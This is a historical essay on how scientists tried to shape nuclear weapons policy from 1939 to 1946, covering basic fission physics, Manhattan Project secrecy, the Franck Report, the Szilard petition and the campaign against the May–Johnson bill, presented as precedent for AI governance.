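# Scientists as governors of dangerous technology: the nuclear precedents and their limits

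## The scientists, the weapon and the posts they held

Physicists, chemists and engineers in the United States, with British and refugee European colleagues, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. After the war, some of them helped govern what they had made. They drafted laws and plans for controlling nuclear energy, advised presidents, campaigned in public and met Soviet scientists to discuss nuclear testing. In the 1970s, biologists took on a similar task when they learned to splice together genes from different organisms, and they voluntarily paused some of the experiments.

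People who think about how to govern artificial intelligence now cite these episodes as precedents. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, compares early nuclear weapons, gene splicing and the polygraph. It concludes that technical experts tried in each case to define the public interest but never had sole control over the outcome. How much influence they did have is harder to say. It depends on some physics, on how the wartime project was organised, and on what one means by influence.

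### Fission and fissile material

The nucleus of an atom contains protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines which element it is. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two and that a little of its mass had turned into a great deal of energy. Frisch named the process fission.

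A splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. Starting from a single fission, the nth generation contains kⁿ fissions. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, it runs steadily, as in a nuclear reactor (a "pile", in wartime language). If k is above 1, it grows quickly. If k were 2, the eightieth generation alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

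A bomb has to run through these generations before the energy blows the material apart, so it needs a substance in which fast neutrons can keep the reaction going. Uranium-235, plutonium and a few other substances can do this, and they are called fissile material. Uranium-238 cannot, but in a reactor it turns into plutonium when it captures a neutron and then decays in two steps. A bomb also needs enough fissile material in one place, called a critical mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller lump.

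The amounts are small, but obtaining them was the hard part. The first test device used about 13½ pounds (six kilograms) of plutonium, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a shorter history from the same department. Uranium's two main isotopes are chemically identical, so chemical methods cannot separate them, and they differ only slightly in mass. One method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones a little more. With the equipment of 1940, one machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect a gram of uranium-235.

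The solution was to repeat the separation many times on an industrial scale. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the gaseous diffusion plant pumped uranium gas through a series of porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross more readily. It was planned as 50 four-storey buildings in a U shape half a mile long. A second plant on the site used the magnetic method, and its coils needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury as a substitute. Plutonium did not require isotope separation, since chemists can extract one element from another, but producing it required large reactors. The design for those at Hanford, in Washington State, specified 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute.

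Both routes began with uranium ore. In 1942 the project could draw on 1,200 tons of high-grade ore in storage on Staten Island, New York, and it arranged for more from Canada and from the Colorado Plateau, the only American source. Many later proposals for control therefore started from mines and factories, since inspectors with the right to look would have found a plant such as Oak Ridge more easily than a finished bomb.

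The hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, came later, although physicists at Berkeley were already discussing it in 1942. It uses a fission bomb to ignite the fusion of hydrogen isotopes, and its power has no inherent limit.

### The Manhattan Project

Scientists largely ran the American research until 1942, later in that period through a government office under the engineer Vannevar Bush. The Army Corps of Engineers then joined because the work required secrecy and enormous building sites. In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an officer who had built the Pentagon, in command of what became known as the Manhattan Project. According to Gosling, the scientists from then on played a supporting part in a construction enterprise. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked on reactors,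 and Enrico Fermi's team there produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. Oak Ridge separated uranium-235 and Hanford made plutonium. Los Alamos, a laboratory on a mesa in New Mexico under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed and built the bombs.

Groves compartmentalized all this work. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes the written rules, which limited each person to the information the job required and divided employees into small teams that could not discuss one another's work. An agreement of June 1943 named the people at Chicago and Los Alamos who could exchange information and barred some subjects entirely. The rules were looser inside Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium for the scientific staff despite Groves's complaints. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* records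 that Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules at the other sites, even though Los Alamos needed to know them.

Many scientists hated the system. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, citing the security policy. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had helped start the project, told a congressional committee after the war that the compartments had delayed it by eighteen months. That figure is impossible to check, and Szilard was not a neutral witness.

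The effect on who understood the project is clearer. In December 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, was already asking for more "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization", which suggests there were few. Congress was uninformed too. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, explains that project leaders worried about legislators because Congress, unlike Germany, could stop the work by cutting off the money. So when the news broke in August 1945, most of the people who could explain the bomb to a senator had helped to make it.

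Secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union. Two Los Alamos physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave it information on weapon design. The Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations in all, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

### The roles they took

Scientists who wanted a say in policy could try to get it in several ways, and each came with a different kind of authority.

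| Role | What the scientist does | An instance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential adviser | Gives officials an opinion in private; the officials decide | The General Advisory Committee (GAC), which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission from 1947 |
| Drafter | Writes a plan, rule or law that others then amend, adopt or drop | Oppenheimer, lead drafter of the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report on placing dangerous nuclear work under an international body |
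| Public campaigner | Works on legislators, the press and voters from outside government | The Federation of Atomic Scientists, which lobbied for a civilian agency to run the US nuclear programme |
| Negotiator | Meets experts from another state to find what both sides can accept | The Western and Soviet-bloc scientists who discussed test detection at Geneva in 1958 |
| Regulator of their own research | Agrees with colleagues to limit what they do or publish | The biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 |

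Advisers get a hearing, but in return they usually have to stay silent in public. Campaigners can say anything that is not secret, but they have to attract attention first. Only self-regulators make the decision themselves, and it applies only to colleagues who agree to follow it.

The same people appear in several rows of the table. Oppenheimer drafted a plan for international control, chaired the GAC and, in November 1945, sat on the committee of scientists that wrote the first rules for declassifying wartime research. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, also in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes early science advice as elite, with most participants coming from a few private universities in the Northeast and a few Californian companies. Robert Bacher, a former division director at Los Alamos, does not fit in any row. He became one of the five members of the Atomic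 Energy Commission itself, with a vote on its decisions. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), reports that he accepted only because he believed the commission would otherwise have no scientist.

The circle was small but divided, so any claim about what "the scientists" advised needs to specify which ones. In a 1962 book the political scientist Robert Gilpin sorted the atomic scientists into three schools, which the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarises. The control school wanted an international agreement with effective checks. The finite containment school accepted that the United States needed atomic bombs to hold back the Soviet Union, but was reluctant to keep building more powerful ones. The infinite containment school, which included Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, thought an arms race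 was unavoidable until the underlying political quarrel was settled. The first two schools overlapped. In 1947 Oppenheimer still praised the control proposals while lamenting that the basis for them was disappearing.

### Technical and political questions

Officials usually wanted scientists to answer technical questions, but the scientists often had views on political ones as well. For example, whether a network of instruments can detect a nuclear test is a technical question, but whether it detects tests well enough to justify signing a test ban treaty is a political one.

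Suppose, for illustration, that a network has a 30 percent chance of detecting any one small underground explosion, and that the chances are independent. A state that cheats once will probably get away with it. A state that needs ten tests to develop a new weapon has only a 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, chance of hiding them all. Two physicists can agree on all of this and still disagree about the treaty, because one thinks a single secret test would matter a great deal and the other does not. Physics cannot settle that disagreement, which depends on what the cheat would gain, what the inspections would cost and how dangerous the world would be without a treaty. In practice, the technical and political questions are hard to keep apart. An expert who reports only the 30 percent chance of detecting one test, or only the 97 percent chance of catching at least one in ten, has already influenced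 the politician's judgment.

Some questions that look technical are only partly so, or not at all. In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that one can put to science but that science cannot answer. A letter in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, found the idea useful but complained that it did not separate questions science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet.

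The bomb project faced many questions of the "not yet" kind. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account by the physicist Henry Smyth that the Army released in August 1945, lists the urgent ones of summer 1940: whether a chain reaction was possible under any circumstances, whether uranium-235 could be separated on a large scale, and whether sufficiently pure materials were available in quantity. Within five years the project had answered all of them. How the Soviet government would react if the United States renounced a weapon was also a question of fact, but no laboratory could have answered it. Scientists on advisory committees offered opinions about it, but their knowledge of physics gave those opinions no special weight.

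### Access, adoption and effect

It is more useful to judge a scientist's influence by three separate tests than by whether a president once listened. Access means that decision-makers considered the advice, adoption means that they acted on it, and effect means that the action did what it was supposed to do.

Suppose chemists in a small town find a toxic solvent from the local dye works in the river. If the town council reads and discusses their report, the chemists have access. If the council bans the solvent, that is adoption. If the river then gets cleaner, the advice has had an effect. But the dye works may switch to an equally harmful solvent, and then the fish still die even though the chemists got everything they asked for. Or the council may have wanted the ban for years for its own reasons and used the report as an excuse. The advice would then pass all three tests, but the chemists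 would deserve little of the credit.

### Main events, 1939–1976

The dates up to January 1947 are mostly Gosling's; those from August 1949 to November 1952 are Hewlett and Duncan's.

- January 1939: Niels Bohr reports the discovery of fission to physicists in Washington.
- August 1939: Albert Einstein writes to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb.
- April 1940: A committee of American scientists begins to organise voluntary censorship of fission papers.
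- July 1941: A British committee concludes that a uranium bomb is feasible.
- September 1942: Groves takes command of the Manhattan Project.
- December 1942: Fermi's team in Chicago achieves a self-sustaining chain reaction.
- July 1944: Bohr argues in a memorandum for openness between states about atomic energy.
- June 1945: Chicago scientists propose a demonstration of the bomb before its use in combat (the Franck Report).
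- July 1945: Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico.
- August 1945: The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan surrenders.
- June 1946: Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control to the United Nations.
- August 1946: President Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act.
- January 1947: The civilian Atomic Energy Commission takes over from the Army.
- August 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
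- October 1949: The GAC advises against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb.
- January 1950: Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.
- November 1952: The United States detonates its first thermonuclear device.
- April–May 1954: A security board hears the case against Oppenheimer.
- November 1957: President Eisenhower brings the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) into the White House.
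- July–August 1958: Western and Soviet-bloc experts meet in Geneva to discuss how to detect nuclear tests.
- August 1963: The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union sign a treaty banning all but underground tests.
- November 1969: President Nixon renounces biological weapons.
- April 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature.
- May 1972: The United States and the Soviet Union sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limits missile defences.
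- 1973: Nixon abolishes PSAC.
- July 1974: Paul Berg and other biologists call for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments.
- February 1975: Biologists meet at Asilomar to propose safety rules for the research.
- June 1976: The US National Institutes of Health issues guidelines based on the Asilomar proposals.

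## Warnings from inside the wartime project, 1939–1945

Before 1945 no law or agency gave scientists a say in how governments would use nuclear energy. Those who wanted a say had to work through friends, journal editors and, later, the Manhattan Project's chain of command. Leo Szilard started before the project existed, by asking other physicists not to publish.

### The attempt to stop publication

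Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, five years before fission was discovered. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions Szilard then had in mind. The patent also made them suspect that he was after money.

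When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took his proposal for secrecy to Enrico Fermi at Columbia. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Fermi doubted it, and he answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

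On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, warning him that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was studying fission, but said nothing about secrecy.

By mid-March the Columbia and Paris groups had each found the neutrons. The Americans estimated about two per fission, barely enough for a chain reaction. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed to delay publication. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the journal to hold the papers. The French had meanwhile published their first result in *Nature*.

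On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Joliot's group. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who had found what first, but journals would delay printing them and the manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to back the plan in Britain, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could build a bomb this way and thought the secret was already out.

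Joliot refused. Smyth attributes this to a letter that had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart traces the refusal to a news agency's mistaken report that the Washington group had already announced the French result, but he thinks the French had other reasons too. They disliked secrecy in principle, needed discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power, and did not believe that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German hands. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr.

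The Columbia physicists then released their own papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). That paper led George Thomson to alert the British government. It also led three German scientists to alert their own government in two separate letters.

### The voluntary review of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard raised secrecy with the US government's new uranium committee and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. At one of the committee's meetings in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

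Szilard had already held back a paper on reactor design. Fermi had just measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which mattered because a reactor running on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Carbon absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he complied when George Pegram, his superior at Columbia, eventually made the same request. Later that year German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too much, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen of which they never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is a guess, and the German programme had other problems, but it is the best evidence that withholding results achieved anything.

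In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, who had not connected their work with fission, published a description of the first step on the route to plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already arranging a review of papers through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates his proposal to April, Weart to about the beginning of June. Editors sent papers they were unsure about publishing to Breit, who circulated them to a small subcommittee and told the editors whether to print them. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date. According to Smyth, the arrangement was purely voluntary and very successful, though most physicists soon joined war work and had little left to submit.

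Unlike its predecessor, the 1940 scheme needed the agreement of only one country's journals and operated under a recognised scientific body. It also came as France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. In 1939 most nuclear physicists had seen no urgency. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, find that these physicists discussed the moral side of the discovery of fission very little because they assumed that any weapon would be a job for the next generation.

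### Bohr's approaches to Roosevelt and Churchill

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the bomb project had got. J. Robert Oppenheimer described what followed in lectures that The New York Review of Books later printed. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and a nuclear arms race to follow. He thought no system of control could work unless states opened up everything that might threaten others, including military preparations. Because he knew how closed the Soviet Union was, he wanted Roosevelt to talk to Stalin before the bomb existed, while the two countries were still allies and an offer would not look like a threat.

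Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944 and came back with encouragement. Churchill was less receptive. He kept Bohr waiting for five weeks, saw him on 16 May for half of the promised hour, and lectured him, according to johnw in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons 2b7*. Roosevelt talked with Bohr for an hour and a half on 26 August, and Bohr left much encouraged.

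Three weeks later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). In it they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the project, which the British called Tube Alloys. They agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and that British–American collaboration should continue after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The State Department's official series prints a row of dots in place of this last paragraph, on Bohr.

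Bohr had proposed a private approach to the Soviet government alone, with publicity only if it succeeded, rather than informing the world. Churchill still understood enough of the proposal to be angry. Bohr had suggested that scientists who knew one another from before the war might make the first contacts, and in *Not just Oppenheimer*, von Hippel (2024) quotes Churchill's verdict that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

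Officials closer to the project did not share the suspicion, but they did not understand Bohr's ideas either. On 22 September Roosevelt called in Vannevar Bush, who directed government war research, and asked whether people trusted Bohr. Bush vouched for him. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records his impression that Bohr proposed immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and British and American control after the war, which is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

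The same note shows how little Bush's own position helped him. Only days before, he and his deputy James Conant had sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson their views on postwar policy. Bush then learned that Roosevelt had discussed the subject at length with Churchill without consulting any of them. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but felt unable to say so because Churchill's science adviser was in the room.

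Bohr wrote another memorandum in March 1945. Roosevelt died on 12 April, perhaps without reading it. Bush passed Bohr's papers to Stimson. Bohr tried to see Stimson but never did.

### The Jeffries and Franck Reports

The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had largely finished its part of the project by 1944, and its staff had time to think about what came next. That autumn a committee under Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from General Electric, reviewed the future of nuclear energy for Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director. Its members included Fermi and the German refugee physicist James Franck. The committee finished the Jeffries Report in November. Most of the report concerned research and industry, but it also warned that no country could count on a lasting lead and called for an international authority to police nuclear energy.

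Franck took up that part of the subject in the spring of 1945, with Compton's permission. He had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War, and von Hippel thinks this experience helped make him alert to what scientists owe the public. The seven members of his committee were Franck, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Szilard. Rabinowitch drafted their report. In *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began by disclaiming any authority on national and international policy. They wrote as a few citizens who happened to know of a grave danger.

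Secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most. British scientists already knew nearly everything, French scientists would catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. The United States could not monopolize uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and would surely find some of its own.

An arms race would therefore follow, and having more bombs would not make Americans safe. An enemy afraid of falling behind would be tempted to strike first, and the United States was an easy target because so much of its industry and population was packed into a few cities. The committee estimated that within ten years a bomb with 20 kilograms of fissile material might equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles. An enemy with ten tons of material, enough for 500 such bombs, could hope to destroy all the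 industry and most of the people in an area of at least 500 square miles. The committee could think of no defence except dispersing the cities, and it asked for experts to begin studying how to do so.

The alternative was an agreement, which the committee believed every great power would want. It thought only mistrust stood in the way, so how the world first learned of the bomb mattered a great deal. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and dropped it without warning would find it hard to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The United States could still drop it on Japan if Japan then ignored an ultimatum and both the United Nations and American public opinion approved.

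The committee also considered what would follow if control failed. It argued that using the bomb early would then make even less sense, because rivals would race harder once they knew it worked. Even a demonstration might be a mistake. But the committee admitted that Congress might not pay for further work on a weapon nobody had seen, and that leaks could start the race anyway.

The Franck Report offered only preliminary suggestions for control. Inspectors could ration uranium ore, which would be simple but would rule out nuclear power. Or they could allow unlimited production and account for every pound of uranium mined, perhaps also requiring producers to denature fissile material by diluting it with other isotopes to make it useless for bombs. Either way, a "paper agreement" without real checks would be worthless.

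The committee was about right that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years later. But the committee's technical forecast was much too cautious. The plutonium device that Los Alamos tested on 16 July 1945, five weeks after the report, was roughly as powerful as the bombs the committee expected in ten years, and it used less than a third of the material. Compartmentalization probably explains the error. The error affected the committee's argument, because the committee doubted that the first, inefficient bombs could make Japan surrender.

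### The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel

Stimson had set up the Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on atomic policy in war and peace. Its members included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton (Arthur's brother) and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Stimson already saw the bomb as more than another weapon. At the first meeting, according to the Nuclear Museum, he called it "a revolutionary change in the relations in the universe".

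Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton formed the Scientific Panel that advised the committee. Fehner and Gosling report that Lawrence's idea of a demonstration came up over lunch on 31 May. Those present rejected it, partly because they feared that the bomb would fail or that the Japanese would move American prisoners into the area. The next day, on a motion from Byrnes, the committee advised using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that historians think Truman made his decision with Byrnes later that day.

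The Franck Report came ten days late, with a covering memo in which Compton assured Stimson that the panel would deal with it shortly. Byers thinks Compton meant the memo to blunt the report's effect.

The panel answered on 16 June in a two-page paper, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It told Stimson that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration and an eventual ban on the weapon. Others wanted to save American lives and thought military use would improve the prospects for peace. The panel leaned to the second view, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It closed by denying that scientists had "special competence" in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised.

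That disclaimer seems inconsistent with the rest, because the panel also judged whether a demonstration over a desert would have swayed the Japanese cabinet and how Hiroshima would affect later diplomacy, neither of which was a question of physics. Von Hippel objects instead that the committee asked only what would make Japan surrender, and so ignored what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack. The panel did not ignore this, since its first recommendation was to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it and to invite suggestions for cooperation.

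On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel on using the bomb, and agreed that the President should raise the matter with Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference. At the conference, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and remarked that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Stalin wished him luck with it. The remark was supposed to carry out Oppenheimer's advice, but Oppenheimer later wrote that it "was carrying casualness rather far".

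### The Chicago poll and the Szilard petition

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, to find out what the scientists there thought. Daniels counted 150 anonymous votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*).

| Option | Votes | Percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost in American lives | 23 | 15 |
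| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46 |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26 |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11 |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2 |

These figures can be combined to support almost any position. Some 85 percent rejected the first option, which was closest to what the government did, but 61 percent chose one of the first two, both of which allowed an attack on Japan. Only 13 percent wanted no use in the war. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan," was also the vaguest. It could mean an explosion over a naval base or the destruction of a city, and Daniels did not define it.

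By then Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition. His first version, dated 3 July, asked the President simply not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, and he rewrote it to win more. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bombs unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, the signers still wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

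Seven people wrote the Franck Report in June, and seventy signed this petition in July. Only Szilard and Nickson did both. Later writers often confuse the two documents. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, says that seventy scientists signed the report. The Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* puts the number of signatures on the petition at 88, but the final version has 70.

Szilard had also sent copies of the petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer stopped it from circulating. General Groves was meanwhile writing to London for evidence he could use against Szilard. The petition itself went through official channels, from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and finally to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves kept it until August, when an assistant in Stimson's office filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw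 it.

### Access and the decision on Japan

The dates make it unlikely that Truman would have decided differently if Groves had passed the petition on. Roosevelt and Churchill had discussed using the bomb on Japan in September 1944, and the Interim Committee recommended it on 1 June 1945. The British government consented on 4 July, according to the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945). The National Security Archive (2017) concludes that Truman had already gone along with the judgment of Stimson, Groves and others that the military would use the bomb as soon as it was ready. Groves had told a War Department official in March that holding back would wreck the reputations of everyone who had authorised the project.

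The White House had already sent Szilard that spring to see Byrnes, one of the most influential men on the committee. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and warned of an arms race. Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage. Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* quotes Byrnes as later writing that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me".

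Better access would also have brought Truman conflicting advice. The four scientists with the best access favoured military use, while the Chicago poll showed that opinion in the laboratory was divided. The panel had told Stimson that scientists disagreed. An official who wanted to use the bomb could have told Truman that the petition's condition had been met, because the Allies had published surrender terms at Potsdam on 26 July and Japan had not accepted them. Those terms were hardly detailed, though, and mentioned neither the bomb nor the emperor's future.

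The invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November, so Byers argues that there was time to try a demonstration first. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered by that date even without the atomic bombs, though historians still dispute this. Leaders could also change their minds about particular decisions. Stimson objected to bombing Kyoto, and Truman backed him. A scientist with Stimson's standing might have won an explicit warning or a longer pause between the two bombs, but seems much less likely to have prevented the bomb's use altogether.

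Policy towards the Soviet Union was less settled, so the scientists' warnings might have had more influence there. But Bohr had met both leaders, and his plan did not fail for lack of access. It is impossible to know whether it could have worked. Von Hippel points out that Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943 on the basis of intelligence about the Western one, and gave it top priority only after Hiroshima. An early approach would therefore have given away less than Churchill feared, but Stalin was already trying to build a bomb of his own.

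## The campaign for civilian control and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After Hiroshima the Army still ran the bomb project, and Congress had to decide who would run it in peacetime. Scientists who had failed to reach Truman through the chain of command could now write to any senator or newspaper, but they kept quiet for two months, until they read the Army's bill. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history thesis on their movement, quotes Szilard's explanation that they had stayed silent because the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve".

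### The May–Johnson bill

The bill began in the Interim Committee, which had advised using the bomb on Japan. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the first plans came from Vannevar Bush's wartime science office, and two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, then made important changes. On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to act quickly, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill. Gosling writes that the affected agencies had approved the draft by then, but the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that it had bypassed the Bureau of the Budget and every other department.

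A part-time commission would set policy, and a full-time administrator and deputy would run the programme. The commission would take custody of ores, plants, stocks, patents and technical information. It would also have authority over research on any scale that involved fission or turned one element into another, which included much ordinary university physics. Anyone who broke its security rules would face up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Anyone who passed on information with intent to endanger the United States would face up to thirty years and a $300,000 fine.

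The bill neither required nor barred military officers in the two top posts. Drueding concludes that it was not an overt attempt at military control, but many scientists read it as one. Herbert Anderson, a Los Alamos physicist, was visiting Chicago when Szilard brought copies there. He reported that people there took the bill to mean that the administrator would be an Army man and his deputy a Navy man, and that the part-time commissioners would leave most decisions to these two officers.

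Bush, Conant and Groves told the House Military Affairs Committee on 9 October that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy, and that the commission needed sweeping powers to exercise it. Oppenheimer had misgivings about the bill's text but wanted a law soon, so that the laboratories could get back to work and diplomats would have something to build on. On 11 October he, Fermi and Lawrence called the bill "the fruits of well-informed and experienced consideration" in a telegram. Arthur Compton, the fourth member of the wartime Scientific Panel, did not sign it. A week or so later Oppenheimer told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill". He said a wise commission would have almost complete freedom, but he did not know whether the commission would be wise.

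These men had worked with generals and cabinet officers for years and trusted them. Their junior colleagues lacked that experience and trust, and some felt betrayed. "I believe that these worthy men were duped", Anderson wrote of the panel. According to an unconfirmed rumour, Groves had described the bill to the panel orally without mentioning the possibility of military control.

The bill's opponents disliked its penalties, but Drueding finds that its omissions alarmed them more. The bill made no allowance for an international agreement and barely mentioned peaceful uses. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge imagined a foreign scientist reading it and concluding, "Those fellows over in the States are getting ready to bomb us".

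Opposition was strongest at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where Groves had enforced compartmentalization most strictly. At Los Alamos, where staff had talked fairly freely among themselves, more people accepted Oppenheimer's assurance that he was working to improve the bill and that public protest would do harm. This wartime difference in secrecy probably explains much of the difference in opposition, though Oppenheimer's personal influence at Los Alamos would also have reduced opposition there.

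### The scientists' lobby

Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had formed local associations soon after the bombings. By 15 October several members were working out of a Washington hotel. They first asked May for more hearings, since he had closed his after a single day. He agreed to one more, on 18 October, at which Szilard and Anderson opposed the bill, Compton criticised its security provisions and Oppenheimer supported it with an amendment to protect research. The Chicago and Oak Ridge associations also argued that a commission that could classify its own actions would be "virtually immune from outside criticism".

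By the end of October, delegates from every major project laboratory had come to Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It had a small office and one secretary. Of the 23 delegates in Washington in November, 17 were under 35. The federation soon became the Federation of American Scientists, which also admitted scientists who had not worked on the bomb. In December the Chicago association launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, edited by the physicist Hyman Goldsmith and Eugene Rabinowitch. Rabinowitch had drafted the Franck Report, and he could now publish the kind of arguments that the Army had kept secret in June.

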